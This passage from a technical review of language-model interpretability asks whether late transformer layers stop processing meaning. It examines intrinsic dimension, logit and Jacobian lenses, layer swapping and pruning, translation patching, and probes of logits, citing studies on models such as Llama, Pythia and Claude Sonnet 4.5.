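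Other coordinates are also reasonable. Park and colleagues note that their conditions leave d numbers free and that they have no principle for choosing them. Their formula also gives rare tokens as much weight as common ones. If you weight tokens by the model's probabilities instead, then for a small δ the variance is about twice the KL divergence between the two predictions. That is closer to what most people mean by a change in output, but the weights then differ from text to text.

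The inner product is still in use, for example in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026). The original evidence for it came from Llama 2 7B, where concepts that should be independent were nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the same pattern appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in thousands of dimensions, so the pattern is weak evidence that the coordinates match the model's concepts. The formula for the distance between two states doesn't depend on that evidence.

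### States and readout directions

The dimension of the states also differs from the dimension of the directions that a lens uses to read them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures the latter for the Jacobian lens by counting, at each layer, how many dimensions hold a given share of the variance across the lens's directions for all tokens.

In the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, the readout directions occupy only a small subspace. The number of dimensions they occupy rises sharply about 38% of the way through the model and again, less steeply, in the last layers. The late rise is expected because the readout directions approach the rows of the unembedding near the output.

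These readout directions stay the same whatever text the model is processing. In the Paris–Rome example, the three unembedding rows would still span three dimensions if every text in a sample moved the final state along a single line, giving the states a dimension of 1. So the rise in Sonnet 4.5 doesn't conflict with the fall in the dimension of late states in other studies. It shows that the output format can use many dimensions, so being close to the output doesn't force states to be low-dimensional.

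### Telling the causes apart

You can test for each cause by changing one thing and measuring the dimension again:

| Possible cause | Measures it lowers most | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue dimensions | Participation ratio, effective rank | Remove the few largest coordinates |
| Massive activations | The same, if the sample includes the affected tokens | Leave out first tokens and delimiters |
| Constant shared direction | Measures on raw states | Subtract the mean |
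| Same next token | Neighbour-based estimates | Use one text per next token |
| Similar prompts | All measures | Add varied text with many possible answers |

Removing a few coordinates is a cleaner test than standardising all of them. Standardising rescales every coordinate, which can raise the participation ratio by magnifying those that hardly vary. For similar prompts, keeping the number of states fixed also helps, because a larger sample can raise the measured dimension by itself.

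None of these tests shows whether low-variance directions affect the model's predictions. To find out, you can project the final states onto their k largest principal components, replace the other components with their averages, and apply the final norm and the unembedding. The KL divergence from the original predictions measures the effect of removing the variation in those other components. In the cloud with one large eigenvalue, the largest component holds half the variance, but if it lies in the effective null space, keeping only that component would give every text the same token ranking.

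Replacing the discarded part with zeros would also remove constants that the model needs, as the experiment on massive activations shows. The projection can also change the norm's scale, so the test is worth repeating with the scale fixed at its original value. At any layer before the last, the rest of the model also has to run on the projected state.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports experiments on Sonnet 4.5 that show how much a small share of the variance can matter. The researchers split each of the model's internal vectors for various concepts into two parts. One was a combination of 16 Jacobian lens directions, which held only 6–7% of the vector's variance, and the other was the remainder. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another using only one of the two parts.

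Swapping the first part put the new choice among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the second part, which held about 93% of the variance, did so in only 5%. The researchers rescaled both parts to the same size, so the test compares their directions rather than the amounts normally present. They tested middle to late layers, not the last few. Still, an analysis that kept only the highest-variance directions could have discarded most of what determined the answer.

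## Do models switch from meaning to output?

The claim that a model switches from processing meaning to preparing output has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, layers up to some boundary work out what the text means, and later layers only turn the result into token scores. In the weak version, the shift is gradual, so a middle layer mostly adds information about the text but already favours some next tokens, while a layer near the end mostly adjusts token scores.

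If models switch sharply from meaning to output, different measures should change at about the same depth, and the model shouldn't settle the form of its output before that depth. With a gradual shift, different measures can change at different depths.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues disturbed layers one at a time in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They either deleted a layer or made it trade places with the next one, then compared the model's predictions with the original ones. Suppose two neighbouring layers write f and g. Together they normally turn the state x into the first of these sums:

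$$\begin{aligned}\text{normal:}\quad & x+f(x)+g(x+f(x))\\ \text{swapped:}\quad & x+g(x)+f(x+g(x))\\ f\text{ deleted:}\quad & x+g(x)\end{aligned}$$

Swapping two layers keeps what both write to the residual stream and changes only what each one reads. If neither layer depends on what the other wrote, the swap has no effect. Deleting a layer, by contrast, always removes what it writes. In the middle layers, swapping did less damage than deletion.

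Models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy without retraining, but the damage varied widely by layer. Disturbing the first layer ruined the predictions of every model. Lad and colleagues suggest that this layer is an extension of the embedding, so without it the rest of the network can't identify the current token. The middle layers tolerated both interventions well. The last layer was fragile in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

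These tests show that layers differ but don't show what each layer does. A middle layer might seem dispensable because it does little, or because later layers make up for its loss. No later layers can make up for losing the last one, so its loss could well do more damage even if it did the same kind of work as the others.

### Four proposed stages

To explain the pattern, Lad and colleagues propose that models work in four stages:

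| Stage | Proposed work | Signs of it |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention to nearby tokens, great damage from disturbing the first layer |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of meaning from the context | Better probes for meaning, but little progress towards the prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn these features into likely next tokens | More prediction neurons, readouts that approach the output |
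| Residual sharpening | Remove features that only add noise | More suppression neurons, longer MLP writes |

Evidence for the first stage includes an attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B. When a word such as "refurbishments" is split into several tokens, this head moves information from the earlier tokens to the last one. Attention generally stays close to the current token in early layers and becomes less local in later ones.

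The change from the second stage to the third shows up mainly in the logit lens. The KL divergence between its readout and the model's final prediction starts to fall steadily around the middle of the network, and falls fastest where prediction neurons become more common. Phi-1 has fewer of these neurons than later Phi models, and its divergence falls less steeply. In roughly the last 10% of layers, prediction neurons become rarer, yet the readout continues to approach the output, sometimes faster than before. This is one reason Lad and colleagues propose a separate final stage.

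They also ran some layers twice in a row, for example in the order 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7. Repeating a block of five layers from the second half of the network lowered the entropy of the final prediction. Repeats at 80–90% depth also improved benchmark scores, so the extra confidence there was at least partly justified.

A later revision of the study added Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, for a total of 16 models. The conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), still presents the stages as a hypothesis. It describes the boundaries as approximate and says that several stages may occur in a single layer, which fits the weak version of the claim better than the strong one.

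They also warn that individual tokens may follow different paths from the average. An average can hide sharp changes. If half of all tokens switched abruptly at layer 15 and the other half at layer 25, the average curve would have two modest steps. If tokens switched at many different layers, the curve would look smooth.

### Brain recordings

*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) compares a language model's layers with human brain activity. Three people listened to 20 hours of English podcast stories while a scanner recorded blood flow in small volumes of the brain, called voxels. The researchers gave the same words to the model and fitted a linear map from each layer's states to the activity in each voxel. A layer's encoding performance is how well this map predicts the recordings.

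They tested three OPT models and Pythia-6.9B. Across the OPT layers, encoding performance had a correlation of 0.85 with intrinsic dimension, which they estimated on separate text and adjusted for the width of the model. They also calculated correlations for each model separately, using three measures of dimension:

| Measure | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
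| Components for 99% of variance | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Participation ratio | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

The participation ratio fails completely in Pythia. A few coordinates with huge variance, like the two in Pythia 12B, could explain this.

In OPT-1.3B, encoding performance peaked at layer 17 of 24, the same layer where the next-token loss of a tuned lens began to fall sharply. Cheng and Antonello interpret this as a transition from abstraction, in which the model composes features of the text, to prediction. The change was more gradual in Pythia-6.9B, where encoding performance and intrinsic dimension both peaked at layer 13 of 32. If these peaks mark the start of the prediction phase, that phase takes up about 30% of the layers in OPT-1.3B and 60% in Pythia-6.9B, so it begins well before what most people would call the late layers.

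The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because neighbouring layers have similar states, so 24 layers provide far fewer than 24 independent data points, and because any two smooth curves that rise and fall at similar depths will be highly correlated. Pythia's training history gives some further support. Across nine checkpoints, the two peaks emerged together and eventually settled at the same layers, so their position isn't just a result of the architecture. The correlation pooled across checkpoints and layers was 0.94, but both quantities grew during training, which alone would raise it.

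Cheng and Antonello argue that the brain resembles models because both build abstract features, not because both predict words. Their reason is that the layers that best predict brain activity are not the ones that best predict the next token. They note that they tested only two model families, and that it is hard to infer how the brain works from its similarity to a model.

### Three bands in Claude Sonnet 4.5

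The division looks sharper in a newer model, Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* divides the model's layers into a sensory band, a workspace band and a motor band. The workspace runs from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth.

They first compared layers by the directions that the Jacobian lens assigns to tokens. For each layer, they built a matrix of the similarities between every pair of directions and centred it. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine similarity between two layers' matrices, computed as Belrose and colleagues did for covariance matrices. It equals 1 if the two layers arrange the directions in the same way, even if one arrangement is rotated. The comparison divided the layers into an early block covering about the first third, a long middle block and a small late block.

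The readouts change at similar depths. The lens's accuracy at predicting the model's next token is close to zero in most early layers, rises slowly through the middle band and jumps in the last few layers. The tendency for nearby positions to share the same top token is strong in the middle band and falls almost to chance at the end of the network.

One of their prompts shows both changes. The model has to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly" on the wall. Halfway through "crookedly", the top readout is "orange" at a range of layers, then changes in the last layers to "edly", the rest of the word. "Edly" is the right prediction only at this position, while "orange" could also stay on top at the next one.

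The researchers warn that the transition is more gradual in some models, and that the middle band sometimes contains smaller blocks. Their choice of layers also makes the transition look sharper than it is, because any change between two sampled layers looks like a jump. They report 25 evenly spaced layers, so neighbouring samples are about 4% of the depth apart, and only two come after the 92% mark.

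Tracking only the top token adds to the impression of a switch. Suppose "orange" has a score of 5 at every layer from the middle to the end, while the score of the next token rises steadily from 0 to 6. The top token changes abruptly near the end, and persistence collapses. The fall in persistence shows that something else has become stronger, and the older content may still be there.

### Reading English before Chinese

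Translation makes it easier to separate content from form, because the same concept has a different token in each language. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used translation to study Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English made up about 90% of the models' training text and Chinese 0.13%.

A typical prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then asks for the translation of "fleur" (flower). The researchers chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, and used the logit lens to track the probabilities of the two tokens across layers. Neither token had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English token's probability then rose sharply around the middle and declined. The Chinese token's probability grew slowly, then rose sharply in the last five layers.

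Wendler and colleagues propose that hidden states pass through an input space, a concept space and an output space. In their account, the concept space is shared between languages but lies closer to English tokens, so the logit lens displays its contents as English words even though the model doesn't translate the text into English first. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) cites later work on Japanese models in which the intermediate language was sometimes Japanese, which suggests that the favoured language depends on the model and the task.

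Even in Llama 2, the pattern didn't hold for every task. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the model's final prediction, which would have removed the English stage they were looking for. The depth at which Chinese appears to take over therefore depends partly on the choice of lens.

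### Why readouts have to converge

A weakness of all these readouts is that they have to match the output at the last layer. No later layers remain, so the logit lens gives the model's own prediction, and its KL divergence from the output is zero by definition. Every model therefore has a late layer where the readout is close to the output, even a model that does the same kind of work at every depth.

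A sudden rise in probability isn't proof of a boundary either. Imagine a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens in which all wrong tokens keep a logit of zero, while every layer adds the same amount to the correct token's logit until it reaches 20. Leaving out the final norm, the readout changes like this:

| Depth | Logit | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.001 | 6.8 |
| 40% | 8 | 0.06 | 2.9 |
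| 50% | 10 | 0.31 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 12 | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 16 | 0.99 | 0.006 |

The probability rises from 0.06 to 0.76 within a fifth of the depth, although every layer does the same thing. The softmax creates the apparent switch, and this effect could explain some of the sharpness of curves like the one for Chinese tokens in Llama 2.

But the constraint doesn't determine the whole curve. In this example, the final prediction is almost certain, so the loss nearly equals the KL divergence from that prediction, and both fall from the first layer onwards. Lad and colleagues instead found that the divergence began to fall steadily around the middle layers, which constant progress wouldn't produce. This could be due to a real change in what the layers do or to the logit lens being unreliable in early layers.

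### Evidence from the states themselves

Lad and colleagues also compared hidden states using CKA, a similarity measure that doesn't involve the unembedding. They found blocks of similar layers in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B and other models. Cheng and Antonello found at least two such blocks in OPT-1.3B, and earlier layers stopped resembling later ones roughly where intrinsic dimension peaked.

Massive activations can also distort CKA. If one state has a far larger norm than all the others, it dominates the similarity matrices K and L. Two layers that both contain this state then have a CKA close to 1, even if they arrange all the other states differently. A block could therefore begin where a massive activation appears and end where it fades. Recomputing CKA without the first token and delimiters would test this explanation.

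Lad and colleagues found more specific evidence by training linear classifiers to decide whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences, using the state at that word. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then declined. This supports a gradual change and suggests that word meaning is easiest to read with a linear map in the middle layers. However, they measured the state at the word's own position, where the late layers help predict the next token. At positions with a different role, accuracy could change differently across layers.

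*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes another test without a lens. The researchers blended the embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the states at some layer for the two pure inputs, and $h_\alpha$ the state when a share α of the embedding comes from the second country. They measured how far $h_\alpha$ had moved from one pure state to the other:

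$$\text{share}=\frac{(h_\alpha-h_0)\cdot(h_1-h_0)}{\lVert h_1-h_0\rVert^2}$$

In early layers, the share was roughly proportional to α. From about 38% of the depth onward, the model represented one of the two countries, and the share stayed near 0 or 1, depending on whether α was above or below some threshold.

Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind the word "workspace", had asked for a test of this kind in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). The theory predicts all-or-none responses to ambiguous input. They welcomed the result but still consider that part of the comparison incompletely demonstrated. The main limitation for the question of output is that the flip stays about equally sharp from 38% onwards, so it supports the start of the middle band but gives no sign of the supposed boundary at 92%.

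### Moving states between translations

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested the order of content and form by intervening on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They ran two translation prompts. The source prompt asked for "book" to go from German into Italian, and the target prompt asked for "lemon" to go from French into Chinese. At one layer, they copied the state at the source prompt's last token to the last position of the target prompt and let the model finish. They repeated this for each layer, with 200 pairs of prompts:

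| Layer of the copied state | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

At the last layer, the model must output the source answer, because the copied state is the final state. The middle row is the informative result. A state from layers 12 to 16 carries the instruction to answer in Italian but doesn't yet contain the word to translate. Later attention heads retrieve the concept from the earlier positions, which still belong to the prompt about a lemon.

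The last position therefore receives the output language about 40% of the way through the model, before it receives the concept. The strong version of the claim predicts the opposite order. Meanwhile, the model can process the word "lemon" at that word's own position, so this order doesn't mean that the form of the answer is set before any meaning is processed. A single layer can work on meaning at one position and on the form of the output at another, which makes it hard to assign the whole layer to one phase.

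A second experiment supports the idea of a shared concept space. Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for "book" from prompts in several languages and inserted the average at the position of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer onwards. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book". The average improved translation compared with states from a single language, whereas it should have been an unusable mixture if concepts were inseparable from their languages. Part of the improvement could come from removing ambiguity, since a word with two meanings in one language often has only one in another.

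The researchers found similar results in six other models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B. But they also cite parallel work on factual questions, where the concept appeared before the language, so the order seems to depend on the task.

### Choosing a script

Some languages have more than one script, so a model can change the written form of an answer without changing its language. Gurgurov and colleagues studied this in Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse models, mainly with Hindi and Arabic sentences in their native scripts and in Latin letters.

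A linear probe's accuracy at identifying the script rose from near chance in the early layers to nearly perfect in the later ones. The low early accuracy is surprising because the two versions of a sentence consist of different tokens, so they should be easy to tell apart from the embeddings alone. The result is therefore weak evidence that information about the script first appears late.

The experiments on attention heads are more convincing. Gurgurov and colleagues recorded a head's output while Llama 3.1 8B processed a Hindi sentence in Devanagari, its native script, and inserted that output while the model processed the same sentence in Latin letters. They measured how much this favoured Devanagari tokens, and only a few heads had a large effect. Inserting the outputs of the five heads with the largest effects at every generated token switched the answer to Devanagari in all cases, but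 inserting them only at the first token did so in 36%. Smaller groups, random heads and the five weakest heads did not switch the script.

These heads affect the form of the output, and they also worked in several languages not used to find them. They are in layers 20, 24, 26 and 30 of a 32-layer model, and the one in layer 20 was particularly important. So the heads that influence the choice of script are spread across about 65% to 97% of the model's depth. In the opposite direction, from Devanagari to Latin letters, many heads each had a weak effect and no small group stood out.

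## Does low dimension mean that semantic processing has stopped?

Low dimension alone can't show this. The inference usually runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- Late states concentrate their variance in a few directions.
- Late states have lost information about what the text means.
- Late layers no longer compute anything that depends on meaning.

You can test the claim about variance with a covariance matrix alone, and check for lost information with a probe. But you have to intervene on the late layers' input states to find out what those layers use.

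### Why one claim doesn't lead to the next

Suppose one coordinate of a set of late states has a variance of 1,000, and another is +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. The participation ratio is 1.002, so the states are almost exactly one-dimensional by this measure. But a probe that uses only the second coordinate still classifies every review correctly.

Results from real models don't support the inference either. Zhang and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension in Qwen3-8B drops in the middle layers, where probes for abstract patterns also worked best, although the two measurements used different texts.

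Nor does lost information imply that late layers ignore meaning. In practice "lost" often means that a linear probe fails. Suppose the meaning of a text depends on whether two coordinates a and b, each +1 or −1, have the same sign. No linear probe gets all four combinations right, but two MLP neurons can compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b)$$

which is 2 when the signs match and 0 when they don't.

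Late layers can also use attention to copy information that the last position lacks from earlier positions. Dumas and colleagues saw this in Llama 2 7B, where the output language was represented at the last position by layer 12, but the word to translate arrived only several layers later.

A successful sentiment probe on the final state also doesn't prove that late layers process meaning, because information about sentiment could persist to that state without any late component reading it.

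### Leaving out the last two layers

Some researchers build this kind of inference into their methods. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) studies the effects of adding random vectors to a language model's prompt, and part of its analysis measures how much attention these vectors get at each layer while the model solves 500 maths problems. The charts leave out the last two layers because, the paper argues, late states have a nearly linear relation to the logits, so late layers act as a "progressive linear readout". The paper calls this output-projection specialization and concludes that attention in those layers reflects output formation rather than reasoning.

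This argument also infers what the layers do from the form of their states, though it starts from linearity rather than low dimension. Its evidence for linearity comes from Belrose and colleagues, but they trained a linear map, called a tuned lens, for every layer, so the method doesn't single out the last two. They also often saw the covariance of the states change sharply at the final layer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that late layers no longer transform the representation.

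The output of a linear map can also depend on meaning. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state separates spiders from ants, and the last layers add a multiple of it to the logit of "8" and subtract the same amount from the logit of "6". The logits are then an exactly linear function of the state, even though the last layers have converted the kind of animal into its number of legs.

The paper also cites a 2021 study by Geva and colleagues for the claim that late MLPs shape the output distribution. This is plausible because so many late neurons raise or lower the scores of related tokens. But the claim is about what the MLPs write, and concluding that semantic processing has stopped requires evidence about what they read. A neuron that raises the scores of years has to respond to something in the text that makes a year likely.

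*From Noise to Diversity* describes the exclusion of the last two layers as "not load-bearing", because attention to the random vectors also declines during generation when those layers are included. The paper's citations can justify leaving the layers out of a chart as a precaution, but they are too weak to support a general claim about what late layers do.

### What a yes-or-no answer still contains

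*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information about an image remains when a model answers a question about it in one word. The researchers used 2,400 computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects, and noisy versions of each. They asked three vision-language models (Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama 3.2 11B) questions such as "Is there a blue cylinder in the image?" They then trained linear probes to recover properties of the scene from the states and logits that produced the answer.

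They didn't measure dimension, but questions with very few possible answers are the kind on which other studies found the clearest late fall in dimension. These are the results for Llama 3.2 11B:

| What the probe reads | Colour | Material | Size | Error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| State at the best layer | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
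| 2 logits ("yes" and "no") | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 1.78 |
| About 40 logits | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.40 |
| About 80 logits | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
| About 600 logits | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Colour, material and size refer to the object in the question, and the numbers are accuracies. The "yes" and "no" logits contain almost no information about these properties, but about 600 logits contain nearly as much as the best layer's state.

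Some of the colour information could come from the question, which often names the colour. But when the question left out a property of the object, the probes still predicted it well, though somewhat less accurately. The question never mentions the other objects.

The best layer was consistently an intermediate one. Fedzechkina and colleagues say only that the last layer is typically comparable, without giving figures. The logits allow a firmer conclusion. Suppose a probe multiplies a fixed set of logits by weights r, with zeros for all other tokens. Since the logits are $W_U\bar{x}$, the probe computes

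$$r\cdot(W_U\bar{x})=(W_U^\top r)\cdot\bar{x}$$

which is also a linear probe on the normalised final state. So whatever a linear probe can recover from the logits is also available, in linear form, in the final state. For colour in Llama 3.2 11B, the logits match the best layer, so there is no sign of any loss by the end of the model. For the number of other objects, an error of 0.88 instead of 0.73 leaves room for a small loss.

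The researchers repeated the test with photographs. They trained probes to detect whether a photograph contained a person when the question was about something else in it. In Llama 3.2 11B, accuracy was 0.93 from the best layer's state and 0.90 from about 500 logits, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The presence of a person is closer to meaning than colour or size is. The question may help the probe, though, because if it mentions a tennis racket, for example, the photograph usually has a person in it too.

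Much of the information is in the scores of tokens that the model would almost never produce. When the probes used only the 20 largest logits for each answer, which is what many commercial APIs provide, colour accuracy in Llama 3.2 11B was at most 0.36.

So late states can retain a lot that the answer doesn't need, at least for visual properties in these three models.

### Late layers and wrong counts

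In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) investigated why language models are bad at counting letters. A typical prompt is "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the right answer is always 1, 2 or 3. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Most models scored only slightly above the 33% expected from guessing.

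Yet the models' states contained the count. Linear probes recovered it at the word's last token with over 80% accuracy in most layers, even for words that weren't in the probes' training data. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%.

To see where the answer went wrong, the researchers applied the logit lens before and after each attention and MLP block. They tracked the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct one, averaged over about 100 wrong answers. Late components widened this gap by the following percentage points:

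| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last MLP | 4 | Negligible |
| Last attention block | 9 | 0.2 |
| Last MLP | 8 | 7.5 |

Datta and colleagues interpret this as late suppression of the correct answer. But the gap can also grow while the correct answer becomes more likely. If its probability rises from 0.10 to 0.30 while the wrong answer's rises from 0.15 to 0.55, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.25. The sample also contains only wrong answers, so the final gap must be positive whatever the late layers do.

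Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" almost every time. A component that always promotes "1" would look like a suppressor in this sample, but it would help with words where the count is 1. It would show that the last layers influence which answer the model gives, so they do more than translate a finished result into token scores. It wouldn't show that they respond to the content of the prompt, because it would promote "1" equally for every word.

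The study's activation patching experiments are more informative about this. The researchers paired prompts that differ in the word, the letter or both, such as one about the a's in "apple" and one about the a's in "ada". They ran the model on the second prompt but replaced one component's output with its output from the first. Let Δ be the logit of the first prompt's correct count minus the average logit of the two strongest wrong answers. The effect of the replacement is

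$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{second}}}{\Delta_{\text{first}}-\Delta_{\text{second}}}$$

A component that writes the same vector after every prompt scores zero, because the replacement changes nothing. One late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B scored around −10% to −15%, so its output must depend on the word or the letter, and the head lowers the score of the correct count.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Datta and colleagues average scores with weights proportional to their absolute values, which gives extreme scores more influence. For example, nine scores of 0.02 and one of −0.3 have an ordinary average of −0.012 but a weighted average of −0.18. They also say this head is in the final layer, which they number 32, but Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers. The result is still some evidence that a late component responds to the content of the prompt, but that content is spelling, so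 the result doesn't automatically extend to meaning.

### Is the answer fixed before the last layers?

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, argue that models commit to a multiple-choice answer at one particular layer, well before the end. They gave four instruction-tuned models 100 questions from each of four datasets and used the logit lens to rank the letters A to D at every layer. They define the hard decision layer as the one where the model's eventual answer climbs most in average rank. On QASC, a dataset of questions that require combining facts, the results were:

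| Model | Decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy from that layer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The paper's captions are inconsistent about whether the fourth column describes only the decision layer or an average that includes later layers. The decision layer did not change across the four datasets for Qwen or Mistral, but it was later on the hardest dataset for Llama and Granite.

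"Decision" is a good description of what happens in Qwen3-4B. The average rank of its eventual answer was 1.04 at layer 25, so at most 4% of its final answers were not yet in first place. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average rank at layer 18 was 1.42. Ranks run from 1 to 4, so between 14% and 42% of the final answers were not yet in first place. Accuracy rose by another 15 points after that layer.

A late gain in accuracy may not reflect further work on the question. When the researchers labelled the options with Roman numerals instead of letters, Qwen3-4B gained 20 points in accuracy after layer 25, compared with 2 points with letters, and its final accuracy was similar (0.77 and 0.72). The questions were the same, so the extra late gain probably came from connecting the chosen option to a less familiar label. That would be output preparation, as the claim about late layers predicts.

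The fine-tuning results are harder to interpret. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, its accuracy at layer 18 went from 0.63 to 0.60, while its final accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.86. The improvement became visible only after the supposed decision at layer 18. The later layers may have learned something about the questions, or they may have become better at expressing an answer that the logit lens can't read at layer 18. Each accuracy was measured on 100 questions, so its standard error is about 3 to 5 percentage points.

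Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that Llama could lose the layers after the decision, up to 43.75% of its total, and keep competitive accuracy. They don't report a separate removal experiment, but the logit lens gives a rough estimate of the effect because it leaves out every later layer. By this estimate, removing the layers after layer 18 would reduce Llama's accuracy on QASC from 0.74 to about 0.59, unless retraining recovered some of the loss.

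### What removing deep layers can show

Other removal studies have found smaller losses. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal cite Fan and colleagues, who pruned up to 17.8% of the layers in models such as Llama 2 and OPT, and Din and colleagues, who saved 13.8% of GPT-2's layers by using linear maps as shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues cite Gromov and colleagues, among others, for the finding that skipping or merging layers often has little effect on many tasks, but add that maths benchmarks are more sensitive. They also cite Csordás and colleagues for the point that extra depth doesn't necessarily improve multi-step reasoning.

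If you can delete a layer without losing accuracy, the layer isn't necessary for that test, but it may still compute something that depends on meaning. Suppose the right answer leads its only rival by 5 logits, and one of those comes from a late layer that uses the meaning of the text. Deleting that layer reduces the lead to 4. The model gives the same answer, so accuracy doesn't change, but its loss rises from 0.007 to 0.018. Self-repair can hide larger contributions.

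A large drop in accuracy is also ambiguous, because a layer that only puts the answer into the right format could be indispensable. The last layer of Pythia may be an example.

Zhang and colleagues also ran removal experiments to compare components at different depths. They first scored attention heads by whether their activity seemed to combine information from several heads or just preserve information the heads already shared. On maths problems, Qwen3-8B had most of its combining heads in the middle layers. When they removed heads from Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell most if they started with the combining heads, less if they chose heads at random, and least if they started with the preserving heads.

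These scores use only the length of each head's output over time, so they don't show what kind of information a head combines. The researchers also skipped whole layers and measured how much this disturbed later computation. That test is biased against late layers because, in a model with 36 layers, skipping layer 34 can disturb only the two layers after it. The results support a special role for the middle layers but provide little evidence about whether the last layers still use meaning.

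### What an adequate test needs

A direct test would change one piece of semantic content in a late state without moving the state towards any of the candidate answers. If the answer changed anyway, the remaining layers must have used that content.

Let c be a change to the state that replaces one concept with another, such as "spider" with "ant". Let $u=\gamma\odot(w_a-w_b)$ be the direction that separates the two candidate answers, such as "8" and "6", where γ is the gain of the final norm. Then remove the part of c that lies along u:

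$$\delta=c-\frac{c\cdot u}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\,u$$

Because $u\cdot\delta=0$, adding δ does not directly change the difference between the two logits if you keep the final norm's scale fixed. Any change in that difference has to come from later layers that respond to δ.

In the Paris–Rome example, u is (0, 1, −1, 0). Suppose c = (0, 1, 0, 1) moves the state towards the concept of France. Removing the part along u leaves δ = (0, 0.5, 0.5, 1). With no further layers, adding δ to the final state keeps the Paris–Rome difference at 1.11. Now suppose one more neuron reads the fourth coordinate and writes (0, 1, −1, 0). The unembedding doesn't use that coordinate, but the neuron does, so the difference doubles to 2.22.

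You can only protect a few chosen tokens this way. If the unembedding has full rank, every nonzero change to the state alters at least one token's logit.

The test also needs controls. Random changes of the same length, also perpendicular to u, would show whether any disturbance has the same effect. Making the change at a middle layer would confirm that the model uses c to represent the concept. The change also has to cover every relevant position, because otherwise late attention heads could copy the original concept from earlier positions.

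Several experiments meet part of this standard. Dumas and colleagues intervened on late states, but they copied each state whole, including any component along the answer's direction. Datta and colleagues patched a head's entire output, which has the same problem. Gurgurov and colleagues found heads that have a causal effect late in the model, but these heads affect the script of the answer rather than its meaning.

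The swap of "spider" and "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes closer, because it changed an unstated intermediate concept. But the directions for the two animals could still overlap with those for the two numbers, which would give the swap some direct effect on the answer. Repeating the swap in only the last few layers, after removing its component along the "8" minus "6" direction, would test directly whether those layers still use meaning.
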